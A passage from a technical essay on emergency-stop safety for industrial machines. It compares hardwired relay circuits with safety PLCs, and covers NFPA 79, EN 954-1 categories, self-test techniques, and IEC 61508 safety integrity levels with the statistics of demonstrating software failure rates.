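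People notice a jumper or other wiring change only if they look inside the cabinet. Brazendale's chemical plant ran for six years before anyone discovered the missing ground connection. NFPA 79 did require protection for programs, such as an access code or a key switch, so that only authorised people could change them. Unlike a relay cabinet, a programmable system can also report every change made to it, and Titus asks whether the control system does so.

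Wiring can also contain an error that ordinary tests don't reveal. NFPA 79 requires the relay coils to be connected to one side of the control circuit and the contacts to be between the coils and the other side. In a grounded circuit, the coils' side is the grounded one. If the wire between button and coil then chafes and touches the machine frame, the current flows to ground without passing through the coil, the fuse blows and the machine stops. Suppose an electrician swaps the two sides, so that the button is between the coil and ground. The machine still starts and stops normally, so the button passes its tests. But if the same wire later chafes and touches the frame, current can flow through the coil and into the frame without passing through the button, and pressing the button no longer stops the machine. Like the missing instruction in the conveyor program, this systematic failure does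 no harm until a particular condition occurs, but a person with the drawing could find it beforehand in an hour.

Programmable systems can control access, record changes and report faults, so the claim that software has none of the advantages of relays is too strong. Gaskill calls these systems reliable and accepts that self-diagnosis improves safety. He objects that with a single channel it may be impossible to be certain that the system is safe enough. Reinert and Meffert's calculation showed the limits of testing, and Gaskill adds that the technology changes too quickly for a service record to build up. This is a good argument against trusting an emergency stop to one ordinary PLC, but it is much weaker against two different controllers that check each other, the arrangement the earlier European clause was written for. It also does not explain why the 1997 rule excluded electronic logic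 without software. The better reason for that exclusion is that a transistor can fail by conducting permanently, but a relay contact can do the same by welding.

### The cost of a second control system

To comply with the rule, users built a second control system beside the PLC that ran the machine, with separate relays and cables to every emergency stop button. According to Control Design, almost everyone still had a hardwired safety system in 1999, even companies that had moved the rest of their controls to digital communication. Many controlled stops were also hardwired in parallel with the normal controls, although NFPA 79 did not require it. Control Design describes a "hard and fast rule" at the time that everything even remotely related to safety had to be hardwired. Engineers evidently hardwired more than the standard required, so some of the extra wiring came from habit.

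The relays also made it difficult to divide a production line into zones. In the online forum thread *your opinion is needed emergency stops*, Vales described a robot that moved parts between a conveyor and a machine tool. NFPA 79 counts a group of machines working together as one industrial machine, and every industrial machine needs a category 0 stop. He wondered whether a button on the conveyor therefore also had to stop the robot and the machine tool, or whether each zone could have its own emergency stop circuit. Relays can be wired so that the machine tool's button stops only that machine and the conveyor's button stops all three, but each combination needs its own contacts and wires. Moving the boundary between two zones means rewiring the cabinet.

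Thomas Pilz, who ran the North American business of the safety company Pilz, complained to Control Design that American engineers were less interested in machine safety than Europeans and less sophisticated about it. He mainly blamed NFPA 79's restrictions on programmable safety controllers, which his company had an interest in selling. The European standard of 1997 had a similar restriction, but Gaskill explains that manufacturers in Europe could either follow the harmonised standards or work directly from the general safety requirements in the Machinery Directive. They could therefore depart from the hardwired rule if they could show that their machine was safe enough, which may partly explain the difference Pilz saw.

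### Naming a technology or setting a performance

NFPA 79's clause on category 0 emergency stops specifies the technology that a designer must use. *EN 954-1* (1996) instead sets the performance that the finished circuit must achieve. It defines five categories of behaviour under faults and applies to programmable, hydraulic and mechanical systems alike, but leaves others to choose the category for a particular machine.

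The two kinds of rule can give different results for the same circuit. A stop circuit with one unmonitored relay satisfies NFPA's clause but not a requirement to keep working after any single fault. Two self-testing electronic controllers that each operate their own contactor might meet the fault requirement, but NFPA's clause excludes them. Two monitored relays satisfy both rules. According to its purpose clause, NFPA 79 is "not intended to limit or inhibit the advancement of the state of the art", but it did so for category 0 emergency stops until the 2002 edition made an exception for approved electronic systems.

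A rule that specifies the technology is easy to enforce. An inspector can open the cabinet and follow the wires from the button to the contactor to see whether they pass through a PLC, without calculating a failure rate or reading a program. A small company can comply without an expert in electronics. Gaskill saw a disadvantage in prescribing measures for machine safety in general. Under the detailed standards they followed before the Machinery Directive, British manufacturers did not have to assess the risks of their machines or ask whether the prescribed measures were enough. He expected the directive to improve their understanding of both, because it set broad requirements and made them keep technical documentation showing how they had met them.

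Some rules require a technology to have a track record. Omron's *FAQ02456 of Emergency Stop Switches FAQ* explains that IEC 60204-1 does not allow a safety circuit that relies on a PLC alone, because safety functions need proven circuit techniques and parts. A new technology cannot build a record in an application where it is not allowed, although it may build one elsewhere. The process industry had been using electronic safety systems for years, as Control Design points out, but its record came from different equipment and hazards.

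A performance rule allows more options, but someone has to show that a design meets it. For relays, an assessor could work out what each known fault would do to the circuit. For software, Gaskill knew of no European standard in preparation in 1994 that directly addressed complex programmable safety systems, though he thought the planned second part of EN 954 might cover some of the problem. He put more hope in an IEC committee's international draft, which later became IEC 61508. Until it was ready, builders who wanted to use software could work from HSE's guidelines and the German prestandard, but neither had the agreement of all the countries where they might sell their machines.

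## The first safety PLCs and how they check themselves

In the 1990s, machine builders could already buy a safety PLC, an industrial computer with redundant, self-testing hardware and certified system software. One of the best known was the PSS 3000, which Pilz released that decade. *Pilz* (2020), a company portrait in Panel Builder & Systems Integrator, describes it as the "world's first safe programmable controller". On its history page, Pilz also claims to have made the first programmable safety controller, but does not name the model.

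### An earlier controller from Siemens

Siemens had a safety PLC called the S5-115F, whose manual first appeared in 1988. Faller and Schütz (1989) used it as their example when they described how such a controller obtained a certificate in West Germany. It was probably not the first safety PLC, because assessors there went by German standards and the state of the art, which included existing certified systems.

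Pilz may mean that the PSS 3000 was the first safety PLC designed for machines. Faller and Schütz cite a standard for burners and guidelines for process plants, which suggests that Siemens had mainly such plants in mind. However, the Siemens (1998) catalogue offers the S5-115F for any use where people, material or the environment could be in danger, which includes machines.

The certification that Faller and Schütz describe began with a safety analysis. The assessors examined whether the controller's structure could be safe at all and which technical and organisational measures it still needed. Failure tests then had to prove that these measures worked.

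Pilz's histories give no launch year, test body or standard for the PSS 3000. German safety PLCs usually got a TÜV certificate for a "requirement class", according to *Sicherheitsgerichtete Echtzeitsysteme I*, a FernUniversität in Hagen course text on safety-related real-time systems. The prestandard DIN V 19250 had eight classes, and a 1990 prestandard, DIN V VDE 0801, set the controller structure required for each. A controller with one central processing unit could reach class 4, one with two could reach class 5, and one that also had duplicate inputs and outputs could reach class 6. More than 95% of applications were in classes 1 to 5.

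For classes 7 and 8, the most dangerous tasks, which the course text illustrates with nuclear power stations, the designer could not use a safety PLC alone and had to combine different kinds of system, such as a safety PLC and a hardwired controller in parallel. German assessors therefore accepted software on its own for most protective tasks while NFPA 79 still kept it out of category 0 emergency stops.

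Cost also limited where safety PLCs made sense. According to the course text, comparing their price with that of hardwired controllers is worthwhile from about 20 to 25 inputs and outputs. In a later catalogue, Pilz recommends its safety relays for simple machines with up to 14 safety functions, and its PSS controllers for complex machines and distributed plants.

### Several processors and what they can agree on

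According to FernUniversität in Hagen, a single channel of microelectronics cannot really be made fail-safe because integrated circuits can fail in so many ways. Manufacturers nevertheless sold single-channel safety PLCs with extensive self-tests for the lower safety classes. In a controller with two processors, both run the same program in parallel and exchange the states of their inputs and outputs during each cycle. If a defective transistor makes one processor conclude that nobody has pressed the stop button, the other reaches a different result and the controller can stop the machine.

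When two processors disagree, the comparison alone can't identify which one is wrong. Self-tests often can, and the German rules then allowed a class 5 plant to continue on the other processor for up to 72 hours. A class 6 plant could continue for up to one hour, and only with suitable precautions, so that operators could shut it down in an orderly way. Fail-safe controllers use redundancy to make sure that they can stop. Siemens also sold fault-tolerant controllers, which use it to keep running, for plants where any interruption was expensive.

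Comparing the processors' results misses any error they have in common. The example system in Siemens' *S5-115F Manual* has two identical processing units, each with its own rack and power supply. Both are slightly modified versions of the unit in an ordinary Siemens PLC. If the chip had a design error that gave a wrong result for certain numbers, both units would calculate the same wrong result and the comparison would find no difference.

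Pilz tried to solve this problem with diversity. Process Engineering's *Triple sure just to be sure* (2000), which relays the company's claims, says the PSS controllers had three processors from three manufacturers so that design faults and bad production batches could not affect all three channels. It adds that three channels gave a shorter cycle than two. Using different processors is a good answer to Bell's warning that even batches of the same microprocessor can behave differently. But all three processors could still share a design fault, because designers at different companies can make the same mistake. Diverse processors also don't protect against an error in the user's program, such as the missing stop input in the conveyor's maintenance mode.

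Two channels can also fail together outside the processors. If both wires from the stop button carry a high voltage unless someone presses it, a metal chip that connects both wires to the supply produces a valid "not pressed" signal. If one wire is normally high and the other low, the same short circuit makes both high, which the controller can detect as an invalid signal. This arrangement still misses a double fault that holds the first wire high and the second low. FernUniversität in Hagen describes signals that rotate through four combinations of high and low, which reveal all of these double faults.

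### Tests of memory and timing

A safety PLC stores its data twice, once normally and once inverted, and checks that the two copies are still opposites. If a one in the first copy means that nobody has pressed the stop button, the second copy contains a zero. The check detects a defective memory cell or interference that sets both copies to one. It does not detect a wrong value that the program calculated and then stored correctly in both forms.

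The watchdog timer catches a processor that hangs, because the program stops resetting the timer. A simple watchdog does not detect a program that runs on time but skips an important step. The Therac-25 software skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass without hanging, so it would have kept resetting a watchdog. In a later safety PLC, the CPU 315F, Siemens added checks on the program's logical sequence to the timing checks.

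Tests take up processor time, so users can set how often they run. FernUniversität in Hagen gives 1 to 200 seconds, depending on the plant, for finding faults that can be dangerous immediately, and 1 to 24 hours for latent faults, which are dangerous only in combination with a second fault. These times suit boilers and chemical reactors, which often take a while to become dangerous. When a roller catches someone's sleeve, even one second is a long time, so a second channel has to be able to stop the motor while the first fault is still undiscovered. The tests then limit how long the machine runs with only one good channel. If each channel had a dangerous failure once in 100 years on average, and they failed independently, the chance of the second failing within 24 hours of the first would be about 1 in 36,500. Without tests, the first fault could remain for years, like the welded relay K1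 in the unmonitored circuit.

### Tests of inputs and outputs

The course text uses a gas burner to explain why inputs need their own test. The gas valve must close within a second of the flame going out. An input card that wrongly reports "no flame" shuts the burner down unnecessarily, which is a safe failure. A card that always reports "flame" is dangerous, and nobody notices the fault while the flame is burning. Each input therefore has an extra test output, which the controller uses in every cycle to check that the input can register both signal levels, whatever the sensor is reporting.

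On the conveyor, this test finds an input stuck at "not pressed", but it misses faults in the button itself. For example, the contacts may have come loose from the back of the button, so that pressing it no longer opens them. Machine builders can send the test pulses out through the contacts and back, which also tests the cable. Loose contacts that stay closed still pass, so somebody has to press the button from time to time to check for them.

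The controller reads back the actual voltage of each output in every cycle and compares it with the command. This reveals a shorted transistor that still conducts after the program has switched it off. But while the conveyor is running, the output is supposed to be on, and a shorted transistor gives the same reading as a good one. The controller therefore switches the output off for at most 0.2 milliseconds and checks that the voltage falls. A contactor takes far longer than that to open, so the motor keeps running.

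Detecting a short is of little use if the shorted transistor is the only way to cut the current. A typical safety PLC output therefore contains several devices that can interrupt the current, according to Control Design. With two transistors in series, either can switch the contactor off. The second transistor does not help if a damaged cable connects the contactor coil directly to the supply, because the current then bypasses both.

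The tests described so far also stop at the controller's terminals. Buttons and contactors cannot diagnose their own faults, so the controller has to check their behaviour from outside, as the Japan Electrical Manufacturers' Association (2011) explains in *Guidelines of Functional Safety PLC*. It checks a contactor by reading a monitoring contact, as a safety relay does. This check would not detect a broken coupling between the motor and the brake.

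All this extra hardware makes a safety PLC less reliable than an ordinary PLC of the same size, because it has more parts that can fail and each detected failure stops the machine. But most of these failures are safe. The Japanese guide measures the tests by their diagnostic coverage:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detectable dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

The highest grade in the machine standard of 2006 requires the tests to detect, on average, at least 99% of dangerous failures. This figure covers random hardware failures, not errors in the user's program. The ILO Encyclopaedia defines a control system as safe if it performs its function "even when anticipated fault(s) occur", and designers can write tests only for faults they have anticipated.

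### An emergency stop with and without a shorted transistor

Suppose a safety PLC controls the conveyor and completes a cycle every 20 milliseconds. The stop button has two contacts, each wired to its own input. Two contactors, K1 and K2, are wired in series in the motor supply. The PLC switches each contactor through a separate output, which has two transistors in series.

The operator presses the button and both contacts open. If this happens just after the controller has read its inputs, it registers the press up to 20 milliseconds later. Each processor evaluates the program, and the processors compare results. The results match and command a stop, and all four transistors are off by the end of that cycle. K1 and K2 lose their current at most about 40 milliseconds after the press and open a moment later. The controller reads back zero volts at both outputs and detects through the monitoring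 contacts that both contactors have opened.

If one transistor in K1's output shorts while the conveyor is running, nothing visible happens, because the transistor was supposed to be conducting. At the next test, the controller switches off only that transistor for 0.2 milliseconds, and the voltage does not fall. The controller then switches off the other transistor and K2's output, which stops the conveyor, and reports which output has failed. The conveyor stays off until somebody replaces the module.

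If the operator presses the button before that test, the second transistor still opens K1, and K2 opens as well. The read-back alone would not reveal the short at that moment, because the output is at zero volts as it should be, so the controller has to test the transistors one at a time to find it. If an overvoltage shorts both transistors in K1's output, the controller can no longer open K1, but it can still stop the conveyor with K2. A single surge that shorted all four transistors would prevent the controller from stopping the conveyor, unless it had another switch to cut the supply to the whole output module.

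### Keeping the user's program manageable

None of these tests can detect mistakes in the machine builder's program, so makers of safety PLCs tried to restrict what a builder could write. Builders usually programmed the PLCs graphically, by connecting symbols for functions such as AND, OR and a timer, while the operating system managed memory, ran the self-tests and coordinated the processors. The Siemens manual for the S5-115F has sections on illegal operations, forbidden memory areas and jumps to program blocks that are not loaded. A program without such operations has fewer ways to go wrong and is easier for an assessor to follow.

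Certified function blocks reduced the work further. A function block is a ready-made piece of program for a common task. One for an emergency stop might compare the two contacts, require a reset after every stop and prevent a restart if a contactor has not opened. TÜV examined libraries of such blocks for safety use, and Pilz offered "approved software function blocks" for its PSS controllers. Builders could also submit their own blocks to be examined once. An assessor who later visited a plant using such a block only had to check the settings for that plant, not the block's logic. But a builder can still connect a correct block to the wrong machine. If the conveyor's emergency stop block is connected to a neighbouring machine's motor, pressing the stop will not stop the conveyor, even though every certified part works.

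The program also had to reach the controller unchanged. Builders drew it as a diagram on an ordinary PC, which translated it into machine code, and a memory fault or virus on the PC could corrupt the translation. In 2017, attackers reached a certified controller through such a PC. Builders could repeat a complete functional test after every translation, but this was very laborious. Alternatively, they could use a TÜV-tested program called a back-translator, which turned the machine code back into a diagram and compared it with the original. This check could detect translation errors but not mistakes in the original diagram. If the original omitted a stop button in maintenance mode, the back-translated diagram would omit it too, and the two would match.

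A checksum is a quicker way to detect later changes. It is a number calculated from the whole program, so if a technician changes the program to bypass an input, the number almost certainly no longer matches the one recorded at acceptance, but someone has to compare the two. Passwords restrict who can change the program, but they don't ensure that the change is right. Tammy Forman, a safety systems engineer at Daimler Chrysler, told Control Design in 2003 that security measures could include special passwords, "but don't stop there".

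Most of a machine's program has nothing to do with safety, and builders change it often. They may adjust a conveyor's speed every week but leave its stop function alone for years. The Japanese guide requires a clear division between the safety and non-safety parts; otherwise, the entire control system counts as safety-related. Pilz put both tasks into one PSS controller and claimed that they did not interfere with each other. Evidence for this claim was essential, because if the tasks were not separate, any change to the speed could have affected the emergency stop. Pilz later noted that many manufacturers and users still demanded strictly separate systems for hazardous processes, partly to make clear who was responsible for what.

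### What the maker proves and what the builder proves

A machine builder could in theory have used an ordinary PLC and supplied the evidence that it was safe. FernUniversität in Hagen considers this rarely practical, because users have no access to the controller's internal structure and cannot add the missing protection. Even if they could, the work would cost several times the extra price of a certified controller.

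The maker of a safety PLC submits it for a type test once, for all customers. TÜV examines the hardware and the complete operating system. At the plant, the expert then checks only the user's program, whether the controller is approved for the required class, and whether the builder has met the conditions in the test report. The current TÜV SÜD certificate for Pilz's PSS 4000, a later system, includes the test report and the user documentation, and it applies only if users meet the specifications in the report.

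This division makes good use of scarce expertise, since few machine builders could test a processor for hidden faults, and the maker cannot know that a particular conveyor has a maintenance mode. The evidence for the maker's part is stronger for the hardware, where assessors can test the response to faults directly, than for the operating system. According to the course text, TÜV examines this software for errors, but software of this size usually cannot be proved free of them. The text still rates these controllers as comparable in safety to hardwired ones, because much of their software constantly checks for faults. This reasoning is convincing for random hardware failures but less so for mistakes in the software itself, because checking that internal values are within permitted limits finds only mistakes that push a value outside those limits.

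The builder's part is smaller, but it includes specifying the stop function, and HSE had found more primary causes in the specification phase than in any other.

### Category 4 on the label

Machine builders also needed to know how a safety PLC fitted into EN 954-1, the 1996 European standard whose categories describe how a safety function behaves when something fails. The table applies these categories to the conveyor.

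| Category | Required behaviour | Possible stop circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | The parts withstand normal use, but one fault can disable the stop | An ordinary PLC with one contactor |
| **1** | As in B, but well-tried components make a fault less likely | A positive-opening button that directly interrupts the contactor coil |
| **2** | Tests at suitable intervals reveal a loss of the stop, but a fault between tests can disable it | One processor with a separate test circuit and one contactor |
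| **3** | No single fault disables the stop, but some faults stay undetected and can add up | Two processors and two contactors, with only partial monitoring |
| **4** | The control system detects each fault by the next time somebody needs the stop, or still works after several undetected faults | A safety PLC with full testing and two monitored contactors |

By the 2000s, makers were rating one product on several scales. The fail-safe modules in Siemens' *ET 200S Distributed I/O System* (2005) were certified for category 4, requirement class 6 and SIL 3, the second-highest safety integrity level in IEC 61508.

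A stop circuit can fall short of category 4 even if its controller meets it. If a builder connects the controller to a single contactor and the contacts weld, the conveyor keeps running even though the controller has detected the fault. Thomas Pilz told Control Design that designers still had to assess the risk, choose the devices, design the circuit for the required category and validate the result, whichever technology they used.

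The categories also gave assessors little help in judging a program, because a controller can tolerate any single hardware fault and still run a wrong program. The Japanese guide calls the categories qualitative. The standard that succeeded EN 954-1 in 2006 combined them with hardware failure rates and requirements for software.

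## IEC 61508: what a developer must show

The international draft that Gaskill was waiting for in 1994 became IEC 61508, a standard in seven parts. Four parts, including the general requirements and the part on software, date from 1998, and the other three, including the part on hardware, date from 2000 (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2005). The standard kept the basic procedure of HSE's 1987 guidelines and added target figures and graded lists of methods. Wilson and Black explain in *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (1997) that concern about software prompted the work, but the draft covered every electrical technology, including relays.

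IEC 61508 requires the designer of an emergency stop to work out how much the stop must reduce the risk and then produce evidence that it achieves that reduction, whatever parts it contains. NFPA 79 had required the designer of a category 0 emergency stop to show that it contained only electromechanical parts. IEC 61508 did not repeal that rule, so for a few years a safety PLC could satisfy IEC 61508 and still be prohibited in a category 0 emergency stop.

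### From a trapped sleeve to a target

For the conveyor, the designer starts with a hazard analysis of what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Suppose that, even with guards, a roller catches a sleeve once every two years, and a colleague is always close enough to press the stop button. The worker is unhurt unless the stop fails, in which case he loses a hand. The company decides it can tolerate one such injury in 500 years. The stop may therefore fail at most once in 250 presses, a probability of 0.004.

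The company, rather than the standard, set the 500-year figure. According to Wilson and Black, the standard sets no risk targets because law and policy on tolerable risk differ between countries. This gives the company a lot of influence over how much it must prove. If it accepted one lost hand in 50 years, the stop could fail once in 25 presses, and the requirements in every later step would be looser.

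The target determines the safety integrity level (SIL). LDRA, a maker of software testing tools, reproduces the standard's two scales, and IEC's overview of the standard (2022) gives the matching risk reduction.

| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 times |
| **2** | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times |
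| **3** | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| **4** | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The per-demand scale is for safety functions needed at most once a year, like the conveyor's stop, which comes out at SIL 2. The per-hour scale is for functions in frequent or constant use. If workers interrupt a light curtain fifty times a shift, the next demand will come within minutes of a dangerous failure, so the risk depends on how often such failures happen. The two scales are closer than their numbers suggest. In the 1997 draft, the scale for frequent or constant use had the same numbers as the per-demand scale but counted failures per year. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so the change to failures per hour accounts for the four extra powers of ten.

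The designer then writes down what the stop must do and how dependably. IEC's example is a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, at SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150. For the conveyor, the specification might read: "When anyone presses any of the four buttons, in any operating mode including maintenance, the motor loses power within 0.2 seconds and stays off until someone resets the button and starts it again. The stop must meet SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 250."

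### Calculating the hardware

Suppose one channel of the stop, from the button to the contactor, has two dangerous failures per million hours that the self-tests cannot detect. That is one in about 57 years. A technician tests the whole stop once a year. A failure can occur at any point in the year, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The average probability of failure on demand, PFDavg, is then:

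PFDavg ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.009

This value is within the SIL 2 band but above the conveyor's target of 0.004. Testing every four months would reduce the value to 0.003.

A second channel helps more. If the channels failed independently, the probability that both are out of order would be about 0.0001, even with yearly tests. But if one dangerous failure in twenty has a common cause that disables both channels, this adds another 0.0004. The total is about 0.0005, most of it from common causes, so a third channel of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

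Self-tests can replace much of a technician's manual testing. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Technical Requirements for Safety-Related Systems* (2011) reproduces figures from a draft of the standard for two controllers, either of which can stop the plant. To reach SIL 2, the pair needed a full manual test every two months without self-tests, but only every three years with very thorough ones. However, with those self-tests, the pair would shut the plant down unnecessarily about every ten months.

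Failure rates for complex chips are uncertain, so in addition to a good calculated figure, the designer must show that the hardware tolerates a certain number of faults. In the draft, a SIL 3 system with complex components had to work despite one fault if its self-tests were thorough, and despite two if they were not.

### Methods instead of a failure rate

None of these numbers covers the program. Wilson and Black write that software has only systematic failures, and the standard does not ask developers to calculate a failure rate for it. A calculated probability of 0.0005 therefore refers only to hardware faults, such as welded contacts and shorted transistors. It would be the same even if the controller's program ignored the stop button in maintenance mode.

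For software, the standard lists methods in tables and grades each method for each SIL. The examples here include entries reproduced by LDRA and Parasoft, another maker of testing tools, and some from the second edition of 2010. HR means highly recommended, R means recommended, and a dash means no recommendation for or against.

| Method | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | HR | HR | HR | HR |
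| Static analysis (examining the program without running it) | R | HR | HR | HR |
| No objects created in memory while the program runs | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that execute every statement | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that take every branch | R | R | HR | HR |
| Tests that show the effect of every single condition | R | R | R | HR |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |

The three rows on tests concern coverage, the share of the program that the tests have exercised. Suppose the program contains the statement "if the button is pressed or the guard is open, stop the motor", but the programmer has typed the name of the wrong guard. One test, with the button pressed, executes the statement. A second test, with the button released and all guards closed, takes the other branch. Both tests pass, and together they cover 100% of statements and branches. To show the effect of every condition, the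 tester also has to open the guard without pressing the button. This test exposes the mistake, because the motor keeps running. The standard highly recommends this more demanding coverage only at SIL 4.

Coverage also measures only what is in the program. If the programmer never wrote an instruction for the stop button in maintenance mode, coverage does not reveal the omission. A formal proof goes further than a test because it covers every possible input, but it too only compares the program with the specification.

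The grades are less optional than the word "recommended" suggests. IEC (2010) marks the annex with the main tables as normative, so it is part of the standard's requirements. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended method has to give a reason and agree it with the assessor. It is less clear what counts as using a method. *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, a German book chapter on the software guidelines, proposes adding commentary to the bare labels, from a paragraph for simple methods to a short essay for formal methods. This seems necessary, because a team that proves its stop logic correct and a team that draws diagrams in a notation with no exact meaning could both tick "formal methods".

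### Validation, assessment and changes

Once the stop is built, the developer validates it against the specification. On the conveyor, someone presses each button in each mode, measures how long the motor takes to lose power, pulls out wires and simulates a welded contact. This checks the finished stop as a whole, including the connections between parts that passed their own tests.

An assessor then judges whether all this is enough to make the stop safe. A checklist for software assessors from The 61508 Association (2023), a British industry group, begins with planning. The assessor looks for a software development plan and a strategy, suited to the required SIL, for buying, developing, integrating, checking and modifying the software.

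How independent the assessor must be depends on the SIL. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* quotes the grades from the 2010 edition. For SIL 1, an independent person is enough. SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. Where there is a choice, a team should take the more independent assessor if it has little experience of similar designs or if its design is complex or novel.

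These terms are more flexible than they sound. Omron says a small company may have to hire an outside firm to find even an independent person, while a large one may use its own staff as an "independent organisation" if they have separate management and resources. So even a SIL 4 system does not necessarily need an outside assessor. Using an outside test body has a different weakness, because the company whose product it examines normally pays it. IEC itself approves no products, so the value of a certificate of conformity with IEC 61508 depends on the body that issued it.

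The duties continue after the conveyor starts running. Under the standard, anyone who wants to change the stop must assess the effect on safety and return to the appropriate earlier step. If the factory adds a cleaning mode, that step is the hazard analysis, because people may now reach into places they didn't before. Replacing a contactor with an identical one takes far less work.

### What failure-free running can prove

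A developer might prefer to measure the software's failure rate by running it for long enough. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, a lecture on how to justify trust in such software, argues that the conditions that trigger a program error occur at random. The Therac-25's data-entry bug was in the program all along, but how often it injured patients depended on how often an operator corrected an entry within eight seconds. Some engineers consider measuring a failure rate a mistake, because a program error causes a failure every time its conditions occur and so isn't random. Thomas is right that the conditions themselves are random, and the following calculation depends on this.

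Suppose a program fails dangerously at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). If T is three times the average interval between failures, this is e⁻³, or about 5%. Anyone who observes no failure in that time can therefore rule out a rate of λ or more with 95% confidence, since such a program would have got through only about one time in twenty. The exact formula is:

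T = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

To show a failure rate below one in ten million hours, the upper limit of SIL 3, the program must run for about 30 million hours without a failure, which would take one device some 3,400 years. If a function acts on demand and fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 demands.

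| SIL | Failure-free hours needed | On one device | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 300,000 | 34 years | 29 |
| **2** | 3 million | 340 years | 299 |
| **3** | 30 million | 3,400 years | about 3,000 |
| **4** | 300 million | 34,000 years | about 30,000 |

The table shows the minimum evidence needed to reach each band. For 99% confidence, the factor is 4.6 instead of 3. The evidence is still usable after a single failure, but the requirement at 95% confidence rises from 30 million hours to about 47 million.

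Together, a thousand controllers with the same software accumulate 30 million hours in less than three and a half years. But Thomas lists three assumptions behind any such calculation, and all three are problematic for an emergency stop.

The software must stay the same while the hours are counted. If the maker corrects an error after 20 million hours, the count goes back to zero unless it can prove that the correction does not affect the failure rate. A maker who conscientiously corrects errors may never reach the total.

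Past use must also be representative of future use. A test rig that presses the conveyor's button every ten seconds can make 3,000 presses in a little over eight hours. If the conveyor was running normally each time, those presses provide no evidence about maintenance mode. A good test would vary the mode, the load, the timing and what the program is doing when the button is pressed, in roughly the proportions of real emergencies, but few people know those proportions.

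The third assumption is that somebody notices and records every dangerous failure. A program that would fail to stop the conveyor looks the same as a working one until somebody presses the button. A million hours without a press therefore provide almost no evidence that the stop works, so for an emergency stop it is better to count presses. At one press a month, a single conveyor would take 250 years to reach 3,000 presses.

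### The dispute over process evidence

In 1993, before IEC finished the standard, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued from this arithmetic that nobody could measure failure rates as low as those demanded of critical aircraft software. The usual figure is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By Thomas's calculation, showing this with 99% confidence would take about 500,000 years of failure-free running. Butler and Finelli argued that running several different programs in parallel would not solve the problem, because someone would first have to show that the programs fail independently, which takes just as much testing.

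Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that if an observer knows nothing about a program's failure rate beforehand, a program that has run for a year without failure has only an even chance of running for another year without one. Thomas uses this result too, but he also states it as 50% confidence that the rate is below one failure per period observed, for which the formula above gives 63%.

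Thomas mainly criticises the evidence that IEC 61508 accepts in place of measurement. He sees at best a weak correlation between the methods a developer uses and how often the software fails in service. The failure rates of neighbouring SILs differ by a factor of ten, yet nobody has shown that adding the methods for the next level reduces failures by that much. He even doubts that all the methods for SIL 4 together would reliably achieve SIL 1. He cites an evaluation of aircraft software that found no discernible difference in defects between the most critical grade and lower ones. This is weak evidence, because it is a single evaluation and it counted defects rather than measuring failure rates, but defenders of the standard's tables of methods have little evidence to counter it.

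He overstates his case for the lower SILs when he says it is scientifically infeasible to produce valid evidence for any of the standard's SILs on the hourly scale. Evidence for the upper limit of SIL 1 requires only 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred identical controllers would reach in about four months. The number of hours does not make valid evidence infeasible at that level, although his three assumptions may. His objection is much harder to answer for SIL 3 and above.

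Defenders can point to the simplicity of stop functions. One with four inputs and ten paths is small enough to test completely or prove correct, so nobody has to estimate how many errors remain. Thomas himself makes an exception for software that has been mathematically specified and proved, though he adds that too few such systems exist to confirm the benefit from experience. This reply is strong for the machine builder's own program but weaker for the safety PLC's operating system, which is far larger.

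Diversity in its usual form is a weaker reply. Suppose any one of three programs can stop the machine, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together only once in a billion demands. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s with 27 programs that different people had written from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. In later work, which Thomas mentions, Littlewood and John Rushby pair an ordinary program with a very simple one that may contain no errors. If tests show that the ordinary program fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and assessors are 99% sure that the simple one is perfect, the pair fails at most about once in 100,000 demands. No test can confirm the assessors' 99% judgement, but the simple program is small enough for a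 person to read.

Manufacturers often cite their field record, which IEC 61508 accepts as "proven in use" under strict conditions. Thomas thinks most such arguments satisfy none of his three assumptions and that customers and regulators accept them far too often. The argument is most plausible for a safety PLC's operating system, because thousands of customers run the same version. A program that one builder wrote for one conveyor has hardly any field record.

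The best reply is to set modest targets. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has a software-based protection system, and its certification required only that it fail less than once in 1,000 demands, which was feasible to demonstrate statistically. International nuclear regulators advise "extreme caution" about claims below one in 10,000 for a single software-based system. IEC 61508 allows stronger claims, with lower limits of about 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour for one system (IEC, 1998). Demonstrating the conveyor's target of 0.004 takes only about 750 failure-free presses, so its builder could support the process evidence with a measurement, provided the presses covered all modes.

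The tables of methods are still useful, because reviews, analysis and change control address the kinds of mistake behind most of the 34 incidents HSE analysed. Using these methods gives good reason to expect fewer errors in a program, but it does not justify a numerical failure rate. The two are easy to confuse because the SIL on a certificate stands for a calculated failure rate in the hardware and a list of completed activities in the software.

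### Two standards for machines

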